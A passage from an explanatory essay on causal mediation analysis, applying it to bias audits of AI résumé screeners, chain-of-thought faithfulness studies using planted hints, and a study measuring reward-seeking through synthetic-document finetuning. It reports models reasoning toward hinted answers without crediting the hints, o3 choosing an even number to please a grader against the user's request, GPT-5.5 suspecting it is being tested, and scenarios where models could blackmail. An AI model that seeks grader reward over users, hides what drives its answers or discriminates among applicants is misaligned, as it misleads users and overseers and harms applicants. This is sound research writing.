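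The scarcity of men with women's names probably also adds to this. To separate the effect of sex from that of names, the analysis must estimate how men would score with women's names. By definition, men are fewer than a quarter of the bearers of any female-typical name, and for most such names there are hardly any. The analysis can therefore estimate the sum of the two effects fairly well, but not how much each contributes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored images of nurses' résumés, the interval for the total effect of sex ran from −0.3 to 0.5 points. The interval for the direct effect ran from −3.7 to 2.1, and that for the effect of name and address from −2.3 to 3.8.

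In the same model's text scores for accountants, men had a total advantage of 1.1 points, made up of +5.3 directly, +2.0 through qualifications and −6.2 through name and address. The estimator probably overstated both the direct effect and the opposing effect through name and address, with the errors offsetting each other in the total. Taken literally, the estimates would mean that the scorer rated women's names much higher but, among people with the same kind of name, rated men much higher, even though it had no other way to identify them as men.

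Photos add a path from sex and race to the score that the list of mediators omits. Yu and colleagues compared the same models with and without photos, and in 8 of 20 pairs the direct effect was noticeably larger with photos. The largest increase was for InternVL with construction labourers, from 0.1 to 7.4 points in favour of men. If the researchers had listed the photo as a mediator, this effect would not have counted as direct either.

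So a direct effect depends on which mediators the auditor included and how coarsely they recorded each one. An employer who reads that sex has a direct effect on a screener's scores should ask about both before concluding that the screener responds to sex itself.

Yu and colleagues say that nobody can observe a model's true bias in realistic hiring, and suggest that later work could test the method on models with a known bias deliberately introduced along one route. The résumés without photos already allow such a test, because the true direct effect is known, and the method fails it more often than not. Since the scorer is a program, an auditor could also avoid most of the estimation by putting men's names and states on women's résumés and submitting them.

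### When the break must be two things at once

The mixed résumés work because an auditor can type a man's name above a woman's qualifications. Other path-specific effects are harder to measure. Pearl pointed out that data cannot determine the effect in the career-break example, from sex through the break and experience to the score, even if every variable has its own independent background factors. He left open which path-specific effects data can determine, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) solved that problem in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

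The difficulty is in steps 2 and 3 of the calculation, where experience had to respond to the break the applicant would have taken as a woman, while the score responded to the break the same applicant would have taken as a man. Avin and colleagues call a variable like the break a recanting witness, because it takes one value along one path and a different value along another. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) describes a recanting witness as having an active path leading to it from the proxy, and both an active and a deactivated path leading from it to the outcome.

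To see why the data can't determine this effect, suppose a screener interviews only applicants who have long experience and no gap. Everyone who takes a break has short experience, and everyone else has long experience. If all applicants were men, 20% would take a break and 80% would get interviews. If all were women, 40% would take a break. We want the interview rate when gaps stay as they would be for men but experience changes to what it would be for women. Under those conditions, only applicants who would take no break whether they were men or women get an interview.

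| | Break either way | Break only as a man | Break only as a woman | No break either way | Effect through lost experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap as large as possible | 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60 − 80 = −20 points |
| No overlap | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40 − 80 = −40 points |

Both rows are consistent with any experiment anyone could run, because in both, 20% of people would take breaks as men and 40% would as women, and the screener follows the same rule. The rows differ only in whether the people who would take breaks as men would also take them as women. The first row is surely closer to the truth, but that is a judgement about people, not a finding from the data.

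Avin and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of models. Every possible experiment gives the same results in both, but the witness changes with the proxy in every case in one model and in only a third of cases in the other. Their theorem is that no experiments can determine a path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness. Experiments can determine it if there is no recanting witness and there are no hidden common causes. They note that linear models are an exception. In the first career-break example, the score was the sum of a term for experience and a term for the gap, so its average depends only on how common breaks are among men and among women, not on the overlap.

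The effects that pass are the ones an analyst can describe by labelling only the arrows that leave the proxy. In the career-break example, the whole effect that goes through the break qualifies, and so does the effect of sex on experience that bypasses it. Avin and colleagues give a medical example with AZT, an early AIDS drug. In their diagram, AZT can cause headaches, which lead patients to take painkillers, and pneumonia, which leads them to take antibiotics. Researchers could determine how AZT would affect survival if painkiller use stayed as it was without the drug, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. They could not do the same for antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly and so becomes a recanting witness.

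Career objectives at Berkeley would also be a recanting witness if they influenced both the choice of department and the committees. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) gives an example from a randomised trial whose organisers invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-hunting workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. They hoped the workshops would reduce depression partly by helping people find work. But the workshops may also raise people's confidence, which could affect both their chances of a job and their mood.

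PopResume has no recanting witness, because it separates effects only by which arrow they follow out of the protected attribute. It also has no variable for career breaks. If an auditor added one, and wanted to accept lower scores for lost experience but not for the gaps themselves, career breaks would be a recanting witness.

### Three ways round, and what they cost

The auditor could instead ask what would happen if the firm hid employment dates, so that the screener saw total experience but no gaps. In that case, 80% of applicants would get interviews as men and 60% as women, so lost experience would lower women's interview rate by 20 percentage points. Experiments could confirm this because neither rate combines an applicant's history as a man with the same applicant's history as a woman. But the figure describes a firm that hides dates, so it may be irrelevant to a plaintiff rejected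 by a firm that shows them.

Splitting the proxy in two, as with the nicotine-free cigarette, helps less here. Robins and colleagues prove that this approach remains closely linked to the one based on nested counterfactuals except where there is a recanting witness. Here both paths run from sex to the break before they diverge, so a split at sex can't separate them.

A second option is to measure a neighbouring path that avoids the witness. In *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) study whether good prenatal care prevents premature births by preventing preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Smoking is a recanting witness, because care may persuade women to quit, and smoking affects both preeclampsia and premature birth. Earlier analyses reported that care raised the risk of premature birth through preeclampsia. One explanation is that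 withdrawal symptoms make preeclampsia worse, and the natural indirect effect includes that path. Bai and colleagues measure only the path through preeclampsia that bypasses smoking.

If every common cause were on record, this would take a formula much like the one for Berkeley. The quantity needed is the average outcome when everyone gets good care and smokes accordingly, but preeclampsia is as common as it would be without the care among women with the same smoking habits. With A for care, D for smoking and M for preeclampsia, this is

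Σ E[Y | A = 1, D = d, M = m] × Pr(M = m | A = 0, D = d) × Pr(D = d | A = 1), summed over all values d and m

within each group of women who share the same recorded background. Smoking has only one distribution here, the one under good care, so nobody needs to know how the same woman would have behaved in both worlds.

Hidden common causes remain a problem. Exposure to violence and racism may influence all four variables, and the birth records do not include it. Proximal methods use two recorded variables as stand-ins for such a factor. The first may influence care but must not otherwise affect smoking, preeclampsia or birth. The second may influence the birth but must not be influenced by care, smoking or preeclampsia. The two stand-ins must also not influence each other. If both reflect the same hidden factor, the analyst can use the relation between them to correct for it.

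This replaces one strong assumption with several others. The stand-ins have to satisfy these exclusions, and they must vary enough with the hidden factor to reflect every difference in it. The cross-world condition must still hold, now among women with the same value of the hidden factor. The method also doesn't recover the effect that passes through the witness, so our auditor could not use it to learn how much of the loss comes from experience missed during a break. It suits human employers better than language models, because a model given only the résumé cannot respond to an applicant's hidden circumstances unless the résumé reflects them.

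The third option is an interventional effect, which replaces each person's own mediator with a random draw, like the lottery for departments at Berkeley. Experiments can determine it even when there is a recanting witness. In the career-break example, applicants keep the gaps they would have as men but draw their experience at random. If they draw from the men's distribution, 80% have no gap and 80% of those draw long experience, so 64% get interviews. If they draw from the women's distribution, only 60% of those without a gap draw long experience, so 48% get interviews. The interventional effect through experience is therefore −16 points, which is outside the range of −20 to −40 for the path-specific effect. The random draw breaks the link between taking a break and losing experience, which was part of what we wanted to measure.

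Caleb Miles raised a more basic objection in 2023. An interventional effect through a mediator can differ from zero even if the mediator carries no effect for anyone. Suppose half of the applicants hold a professional licence. The screener interviews every licensed applicant, and interviews the others only if they have long experience. Each licensed applicant would have long experience if male and short experience if female, while the others would have long experience either way. Then everyone gets an interview whatever their sex, and experience carries no effect of sex for any individual.

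The interventional effect compares interview rates when each applicant's experience is drawn at random from the women's distribution rather than the men's. With the men's distribution, everyone draws long experience and gets an interview. With the women's, half of the draws are short, so half of the unlicensed applicants lose their interviews and the rate falls to 75%. The effect is therefore −25 points. It arises because the random draw gives unlicensed applicants the short experience that licensed women have, and the screener judges unlicensed applicants by their experience.

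If licences were on record, the analyst could draw separately for people with and without one, and the effect would disappear. The usual definition allows this only for facts that the proxy does not affect, so the analyst can't do the same for career breaks. An interventional effect therefore cannot refute the sharp null hypothesis that sex has no effect through experience for anyone. It still predicts the result of a real lottery, but it is poor evidence that a screener disadvantaged anyone through their experience.

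### Who decides which routes are allowed?

Most methods in this field take a list of disallowed paths as input. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed in 2018 to train predictors so that the effect along those paths stays within set limits. Silvia Chiappa proposed in 2019 to correct a person's features for influence that reached them along those paths. Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim (2024) made the list easier to write by using a standard diagram that sorts variables into the protected attribute, its confounders, its mediators and the outcome. Yu and colleagues build on that diagram. Choosing which paths to list is still a judgement about what to excuse, as was choosing the resolving variables in the Berkeley case.

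Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, let the user choose which effects to remove. Their system helps language models write invented profiles, for example of applicants for testing an employment service. The user might remove direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep effects that pass through education. The system adjusts a model of the population to match the user's choices, draws the facts of each profile from it, and has the language model write the story around them. When users removed every effect, the remaining gaps were statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons, across four language models. When they kept the effects through education in an artificial population, a salary gap remained, as it should. The researchers say choosing which effects to remove requires expertise and consideration of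 the people affected.

The choice of which mediators to accept also depends on which effects the data can determine. Okanović and colleagues give a sufficient condition for removing effects correctly. A user who accepts a mediator must also accept every variable that the protected attribute affects and that directly affects that mediator. Education meets the condition in their example because no other mediator comes before it. Experience would not meet it in the career-break example unless the user also accepted the break, and with it the screener's penalty for gaps. An employer could then end up defending the penalty in order to meet the condition, regardless of whether the penalty is fair. Okanović and colleagues add that stronger assumptions may make other choices possible.

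A mediator can also seem legitimate if no one examines what causes it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a tool that American health-care providers apply to about 200 million people a year. It selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Black patients face more barriers to care, so less is spent on them at the same level of illness. Only 17.7% of the patients the tool selected were Black, and researchers estimated that the share would have been 46.5% without this bias. An analyst might have accepted spending as a mediator because it seems a natural measure of need and insurers have a business interest in it, but doing so would have excused the whole difference. Carey and Wu argue that anyone who chooses a fairness measure without help from philosophy, sociology and law can only hope that its effects on society will be good.

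Yu and colleagues describe their sorting of mediators as one reasonable option among others. They count education as a business necessity in all five occupations, which few people would dispute for nurses. An American court might dispute it for construction labourers, because in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required high-school diplomas without showing that the jobs needed them. When Llama 3.1 scored labourers, white applicants gained half a point through qualifications. The published results combine education and experience in one number, so a reader who accepts experience as a reason but rejects diplomas can't tell how much of that half point came from each.

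## A hint in the prompt and the reasoning it produces: effects in a system that can be rerun

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is a mediator between the prompt and the answer. The prompt can also affect the answer directly, because the model can still read it when choosing an answer. An auditor can separate the two routes by combining one prompt with the reasoning written for another, much as an auditor of a résumé screener can put a man's name above a woman's qualifications.

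Researchers often study this with planted hints. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave five language models multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, first without a hint and then with one. The hint pointed to an option chosen at random from those the model had not picked the first time. Here the hint is the proxy, P, the written reasoning is the mediator, M, and the answer is the action, Y. The researchers used three kinds of hint:

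- Professor: a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, A.
- Metadata: a machine-readable tag that gives the answer.
- Black squares: squares that mark the correct option in each worked example before the question, and the hinted option in the question itself.

Earlier studies called a model's reasoning unfaithful if such a hint changed the answer and the model did not credit the hint. By this test, the reasoning of three smaller models was unfaithful in at least 80% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning can leave out the hint and still contribute to the answer, and they used mediation analysis to test whether it did.

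### Four combinations of prompt and reasoning

Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint, and let c and c_h be the reasoning the model writes for each. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading prompt x and reasoning c. The two effects are

natural direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

natural indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

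where E is the average over questions. For the direct effect, the auditor pastes the reasoning the model wrote without the hint under the prompt that contains the hint, and the model only has to choose an option. For the indirect effect, the auditor pastes the hinted reasoning under the plain prompt. These are the definitions from the Berkeley case, with the unhinted run as the reference.

An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose the probabilities of the hinted answer are as follows:

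| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The total effect is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30, which leaves 0.25 that appears only when the hint and the hinted reasoning are both present:

0.85 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.25

*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) treats this remainder as a separate part of the total, the mediated interaction. For example, a model that sees the hint might stop reasoning once two options are left, and then choose the hinted one. With the same unfinished reasoning but no hint, the model would be undecided. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) compares the interaction to reversible damage. Acid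 reflux inflames the gullet, and the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues, but it heals if the reflux stops. For the patient who recovered only with both the drug and aspirin, the whole effect was an interaction.

Whether the direct or the indirect effect is larger can depend on where the interaction is counted. In the example, the indirect effect is 0.30 and the direct effect is 0.20, but adding the interaction to the direct effect raises it to 0.45. Both of Zaman and Srivastava's formulas leave the interaction out.

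The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the hint alone or the hinted reasoning alone raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, and both together raise it to 0.97. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 1.80, although the total effect is 0.92. Either route alone produces nearly the whole effect, so removing one would lower the probability only from 0.97 to 0.95.

### Why one extra query is enough

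At Berkeley, nobody could observe men treated as women in the departments they chose as men. The corresponding combination here is p(x_h, c), which an auditor can get with one extra query because the model accepts any pair of prompt and reasoning. The auditor doesn't need the cross-world condition, because they pair each question with the reasoning the model actually wrote for it. A difficult question may affect both the reasoning and the answer, but the question is the same in all four combinations.

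Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, worked out the theory of such experiments for human subjects. In their crossover design, each subject goes through two rounds, and in the second the experimenter reverses the treatment and sets the mediator to the value it had in the first. The results identify the natural indirect effect if the first round does not influence the second and a mediator value that the experimenter imposes has the same effect as one that arises naturally.

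Survey respondents remember the first round, so *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) suggests interviewing them again weeks later, which makes the first assumption more plausible but costs more. A language model with fixed weights and an empty conversation retains nothing from the first run, so the first assumption holds, but the second may still fail.

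Randomly assigning both the hint and the reasoning would not be enough to measure the hint's effect through the reasoning. Suppose, adapting an example from Imai and colleagues, that a hint makes a model reason at length on half the questions and briefly on the rest, and that without the hint it does the opposite. With the hint in the prompt, the model gives the hinted answer on the first half only after long reasoning and on the second half only after brief reasoning. Every answer then depends on the change in reasoning. But if an experimenter assigned long and brief reasoning at random, the model would give the hinted answer half the time after either kind, and the reasoning would seem to have no effect. The experimenter could detect the effect by keeping the hint in the prompt and running each question twice, once with the reasoning the model produced with the hint and once with the reasoning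 it produced without it.

For their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava had the models generate the most probable next word at every step. Each prompt then produces only one piece of reasoning, so an auditor can observe all four probabilities for a single question and settle even the case-level claim.

Models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, therefore make claims only about distributions. Suppose adding a fact to a prompt raises the rate of correct answers from 60% to 80%. If the model would still get at most 60% right without relying on the fact, at least a quarter of the correct answers are due to the fact, but the experiment does not show which ones.

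### Which hints worked through the reasoning

Under the Professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. So the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence even though the models did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma 3 4B on two sets of questions, but smaller for Llama 3 8B on two.

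The other hints gave a clearer pattern. The direct effect was generally larger under the Metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger under the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the tag gives the model the answer, which it can justify afterwards, while the squares are subtle enough to affect the answer through the reasoning.

Another of their tests supports this. They kept the hint in the prompt, replaced all of the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows the results for the two larger models on one set of 500 questions. In "silent" cases, the model switched to the hinted answer without crediting the hint.

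| Hint | Llama 3.3 70B: answers that switched to the hint | Silent cases changed by removing the reasoning | Qwen-3-32B: answers that switched to the hint | Silent cases changed by removing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 174 | 15 of 120 | 84 | 31 of 55 |
| Metadata | 488 | 1 of 471 | 156 | 36 of 146 |
| Black squares | 6 | 3 of 6 | 65 | 47 of 65 |

With the Metadata hint in its prompt, Llama rarely needed the reasoning to reach the hinted answer. The reasoning may still have influenced the answer when it was present, since the direct route from the hint and the route through the reasoning may each have been sufficient.

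Qwen-3-32B, the only one of the five models that the researchers ran in a dedicated reasoning mode, had negative indirect effects under the Metadata hint on both sets of questions it answered. Combining the plain prompt with the reasoning from the hinted run made the hinted answer less likely than combining it with the original reasoning. The model had switched to the hinted answer in all these cases, so the hint's direct effect must have outweighed the negative effect of the reasoning, at least on average. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning may play a suppressive role. The negative effects cannot be larger in magnitude than the probability of the hinted answer in the unhinted run, which tends to be low because the researchers chose the hint from options the model had rejected.

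### Where in the reasoning the influence builds up

A positive indirect effect does not show that the model made its decision while reasoning. In the examples that Zaman and Srivastava print, the reasoning ends by naming an answer. If the swapped text includes that last sentence, the model can copy the answer from it, so even a justification written after the decision would have a large indirect effect. To rule this out, researchers need to know how much the earlier sentences influence the model's answer.

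Text inserted into the reasoning can change what a model says. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports on three models that included an expected item in over 99% of their responses. When the researchers inserted hints against the item into the reasoning, the two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 included it 26% or 44% of the time, depending on the type of hint. But *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which alters models' internal states at the words of the reasoning, finds cases in which plausible reasoning has almost no influence on the answer.

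Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced a hint's influence sentence by sentence. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 questions with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer, and found 40 on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence under the question, with the hint removed, and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The indirect effect of the opening sentences alone is the rate of the hinted answer in each set of continuations minus its rate without a hint.

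The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For instance, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. Since the model continued the biased reasoning even without the hint in its prompt, each bias was probably too small to look like an obvious mistake.

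The timing seems to depend on what the hint contains. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same model on medical questions. Some prompts contained invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and others only asserted that the answer was correct. The comparison used 20 pieces of reasoning of each kind, none of which mentioned the misleading sentence. The typical probability of the wrong answer reached one half about 35% of the way through the reasoning with invented evidence, and 72% of the way through with a bare assertion.

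This fits the finding that Metadata hints, which also just give the answer, work mostly by the direct route. But models may commit to an answer late even without a misleading assertion. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not cut up reasoning from prompts without misleading sentences for comparison, so they cannot tell how much of the late rise comes from the assertion.

Bürger and colleagues studied the direct effect. They had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records with and without one fact, such as the patient's sex or an entry about the hormone thyroxine. In cases where the model almost never reached the correct diagnosis without reasoning, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine entry at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never attributed the diagnosis to either.

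To locate the influence, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without the fact in the prompt, interrupted it at 20 points, and asked for an immediate answer each time. They found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. At that point, they added the fact to the prompt and kept the reasoning so far fixed. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. The rest of the influence required the reasoning, either alone or in combination with the fact.

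These figures are not directly comparable with Zaman and Srivastava's because the two teams held different things fixed. When Zaman and Srivastava pasted old reasoning under a hinted prompt, the model processed that reasoning again with the hint in its context, so their direct effect includes any change in how the model represents the reasoning internally. Bürger and colleagues also froze the internal state, which excludes such changes from the direct effect.

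### What can distort a swap

The swap relies on the assumption that pasted reasoning works like reasoning the model has just written. That assumption may be wrong if the model would be unlikely to write the pasted text after that prompt. Macar and colleagues tested this in scenarios where models could blackmail someone, by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail. Sentences the model had generated at that point affected the decision much more than handwritten sentences or sentences taken from other reasoning, whose effects were small and unstable. Swaps may therefore understate the influence of reasoning.

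Models can sometimes detect inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9% to 35% of inserted passages that went against its preferences. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models are less certain about the next word when continuing another model's text than when continuing their own. The hint experiments use the model's own text, which should reduce the problem, but the model wrote that text in response to a different prompt.

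Zaman and Srivastava kept only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, which also limits their results. They left out questions where a hint pushed the model in opposite directions by the two routes and the answer stayed the same. On one set of 2,376 questions, Gemma switched 2,282 times under the Metadata hint but only 69 times under the black squares. Comparing the two hints therefore means comparing nearly all the questions with an unusually susceptible 3%, so some of the difference between the routes may come from the questions rather than the hints.

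The researchers also kept only reasoning that did not credit the hint. Reasoning such as "the professor says A, so I will choose A" probably influences the answer a lot, and leaving it out may make the indirect route look weaker than it is in general. Whether a question is included also depends partly on chance. In 16 attempts per question under the Professor hint, Gemma credited the hint at least once on nearly 90% of the questions.

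A language model judged whether the reasoning credited the hint, and it did so poorly. The researchers labelled 100 cases by hand and found that the judge had an accuracy of 80%, a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These rates imply that it found five of the 16 cases that credited the hint and wrongly flagged nine others. Labelling every case as not crediting the hint would have been right 84 times. The researchers repeated their other tests using only reasoning that contained no hint-related words, and the results hardly changed. They excluded Qwen-3-32B from one part of the mediation analysis because all its reasoning contained such words, so they seem to have used the same filter there.

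Bürger and colleagues used a better judge, which agreed with 93% to 95% of their hand labels. For each apparent failure to mention an influence, they also checked ten random pieces of reasoning by hand and found no errors.

Rerunning is harder when the model acts as an agent. Suppose it reads a hint, emails a supplier and then chooses an offer. The supplier's reply is also a mediator, and the supplier will remember the first email when the auditor sends a second. Imai and colleagues had to assume that this kind of carry-over was absent in human subjects. A simulated supplier avoids the problem, but the auditor then measures effects in the simulation. Even for simple questions, outsiders cannot swap a model's full reasoning if its developer keeps it hidden.

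### Does the reasoning excuse the hint?

The claim that a model ignores hints is about the total effect. If a hint leads a model to write a biased argument and that argument determines the answer, the answer depends on the hint. Measuring only the direct effect would miss this dependence whenever the hint worked entirely through the model's reasoning. In the Berkeley case, an analyst could look only at the direct effect if they accepted department choice as a legitimate reason.

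The cases differ in who produces the mediator. Applicants chose their departments, and the committees decided on the applications they received. The model writes the reasoning itself, so the reasoning is part of the policy under audit. The same applies when a model screens résumés. Macar and colleagues found that sentences calling a candidate overqualified strongly reduced the chance of an interview, and that the name on a résumé could change which reasons the model wrote. An employer could hardly defend a rejection on the grounds that the name only made the model more likely to write "overqualified".

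Some influence through reasoning may still be acceptable. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model first answers that fossilised wood in an Arizona desert shows that the area used to be a desert. After a professor's hint, it reasons that trees grow in forests and correctly answers "forest". In another, a model first explains that a computer needs a closed electrical path. After a Metadata hint, it writes that the path must be unobstructed and therefore "open". Both changes could produce the same indirect effect, so anyone who wants to excuse only the first has to judge the arguments.

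Whether a model should rely on a hint is also a separate question from whether it should admit doing so. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers to a changed prompt, such as one without the hint. The training made the influence of hints much easier to detect, but they deliberately took no position on which evidence a model should use. A model trained this way might still defer to the professor every time, as long as its reasoning made that clear.

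## What a model believes its grader rewards: one influence measured against another

An auditor can remove a hint from the prompt and run the model again, but other influences on a model's behaviour come from its training and don't appear in the prompt. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained model may write tidy code because users want it, or because it expects a grader to reward it. Both motives lead to the same code as long as graders reward what users want.

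In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues try to tell the two motives apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The proxy P is such a belief, and the action Y is what the model writes or does. A model counts as believing something if it answers and acts as though it were true. In one of their examples, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasons that it should satisfy the grader and gives an even number.

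### Why not write it in the prompt?

The easiest intervention would be a sentence in the prompt about what the grader rewards, but it can change more than one belief. The experiment needs claims that are false and sometimes absurd, such as a claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on one way of writing loops, and the model may not believe them. It may also conclude that someone is testing it and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

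In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found evidence that a small model, Qwen3-8B, disbelieved false facts in its prompt. When the model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They also translated the model's internal activity into words, and terms such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often than in a model that had learned its false fact through training.

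Højmark and colleagues saw signs of the second problem when they described conflicting preferences in a user's message to GPT-5.5. The model favored the grader over two other parties by 19 and 40 percentage points. When they added a one-line label, "subtle_bug", which tends to make models wonder whether someone is testing them, the figures fell to −9 and −5. In one transcript the model wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

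The prompt version also showed no consistent rise in reward-seeking over o3's training. The researchers count this against the method partly because they expected a rise, which is somewhat circular. A better reason to distrust the method is that its result changes sign when someone adds an irrelevant label.

### Training a belief into the model

They therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which gives a model a belief through further training. First they describe an imaginary world in which the belief is true. A language model extracts the main facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles. They then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents word by word, as in its original training. After this training, the prompt doesn't need to include a claim that the model might doubt.

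Most of the beliefs concern coding style. In Python, a programmer can build a list in a single line, called a list comprehension, or step by step in a for-loop. One invented document is a training video script in which an engineer explains that OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions. The researchers chose such features because neither option is more correct, so there is little reason to switch except to follow someone's preference. They also kept examples of AI models obeying graders out of the documents, so that a model could not just imitate behaviour it had read about.

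### The first measure and why it failed

In the first version of the experiment, each model learned the preference of one authority. One copy read documents in which the authority prefers comprehensions, and a second copy read documents in which it prefers loops. The measure was the difference in how often the two copies wrote comprehensions. This difference amounts to a total effect, because it includes every route from the belief to the code.

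To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models trained to please one particular authority. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, although it should have been largest for the one the model was trained to please. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had been given documents about a fictional European regulation that prefers list comprehensions. On a simple Python task, its reasoning went from what leadership would expect, to leadership's concern for complying with European law, to the conclusion that leadership wanted comprehensions.

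Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. The belief about the regulation changed the belief about leadership, which changed the code, so the second belief was a mediator.

A model that cares only about users could also write more comprehensions after learning that graders reward them. It could reasonably infer that users like them too, since developers presumably want graders to reflect what users want. Its total effect could then be as large as that of a model that only wanted a high score. The researchers suspect that the document training adds to the problem by making the new preference so prominent that the model attributes it to other authorities as well. A more precise way of editing beliefs might prevent this, but the model could still reasonably infer that users share the graders' preference.

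### Setting the grader against the developer

The solution was to teach each of two copies of the model that the grader and the developer have opposite preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy has absorbed both beliefs and writes comprehensions, its reason can't be that it thinks the developer likes them.

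Let R(g, d) be the rate at which a model writes comprehensions. Here g is 1 if it believes that the grader prefers comprehensions and 0 if it believes that the grader prefers loops, and d is the same for the developer. The contrastive gap is

gap = R(1, 0) − R(0, 1)

A positive gap means that the model agrees with the grader more than with the developer. The researchers also compare the grader with two other authorities, the users of language models and European law. They gave each authority the same number of documents and almost the same amount of text.

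The blog post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that reading thousands of documents about comprehensions could make a model write more of them simply by bringing them to mind. The contrastive design also deals with this problem, because both copies read as much in favour of comprehensions as in favour of loops.

### What the gap adds up

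The gap is not itself a controlled direct effect, the change in the action when one variable changes and the other stays fixed, because both beliefs change between the two copies. The following analysis, which does not appear in the paper or the blog post, shows how they are related. Adding and subtracting R(0, 0), the rate when both authorities prefer loops, gives

gap = [R(1, 0) − R(0, 0)] − [R(0, 1) − R(0, 0)]

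The first bracket is the controlled direct effect of the belief about the grader when the developer prefers loops. The second is the controlled direct effect of the belief about the developer when the grader prefers loops. The gap is therefore the grader's effect minus the developer's. The same step works with log-odds, which the researchers use to report many of their results.

Suppose a model writes comprehensions at these rates:

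| | Developer prefers loops | Developer prefers comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader prefers loops** | 10% | 60% |
| **Grader prefers comprehensions** | 40% | 70% |

The contrastive experiment would measure only the 40% and 60% rates, giving a gap of −20 points in the developer's favour. With the developer preferring loops, the belief about the grader raises the rate from 10% to 40%, an effect of 30 points, so the model does not ignore its grader. The gap is negative because the developer's effect is larger, at 50 points.

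A gap of zero means that the two beliefs have equally large effects. A model that ignores both authorities and writes comprehensions half the time has a gap of zero. So does a model that does what the authorities want when they agree and picks a side at random when they disagree, although each belief has an effect of 50 points on that model.

To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to train two more copies, one that believes both authorities prefer loops and one that believes both prefer comprehensions. The first would supply the 10% in the table and the second the 70%. The 70% figure shows that the grader's effect shrinks to 10 points when the developer prefers comprehensions, and the developer's effect shrinks to 30 points when the grader does. The difference between the effects is 20 points with either copy as the reference, so the researchers can't tell from it that the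 influence of one belief depends on the other.

The extra copies would differ in how much praise of comprehensions they read. A copy with two authorities in favour of comprehensions would read twice as much as a copy with one, so the separate effects would include the effect of reminding the model of comprehensions. European law could help to correct for this if its only influence on a model were through that reminder. Subtracting its effect from the grader's would then leave the grader's own effect. But this assumption can fail, as it did for the model that wrote comprehensions because it thought leadership cared about European law.

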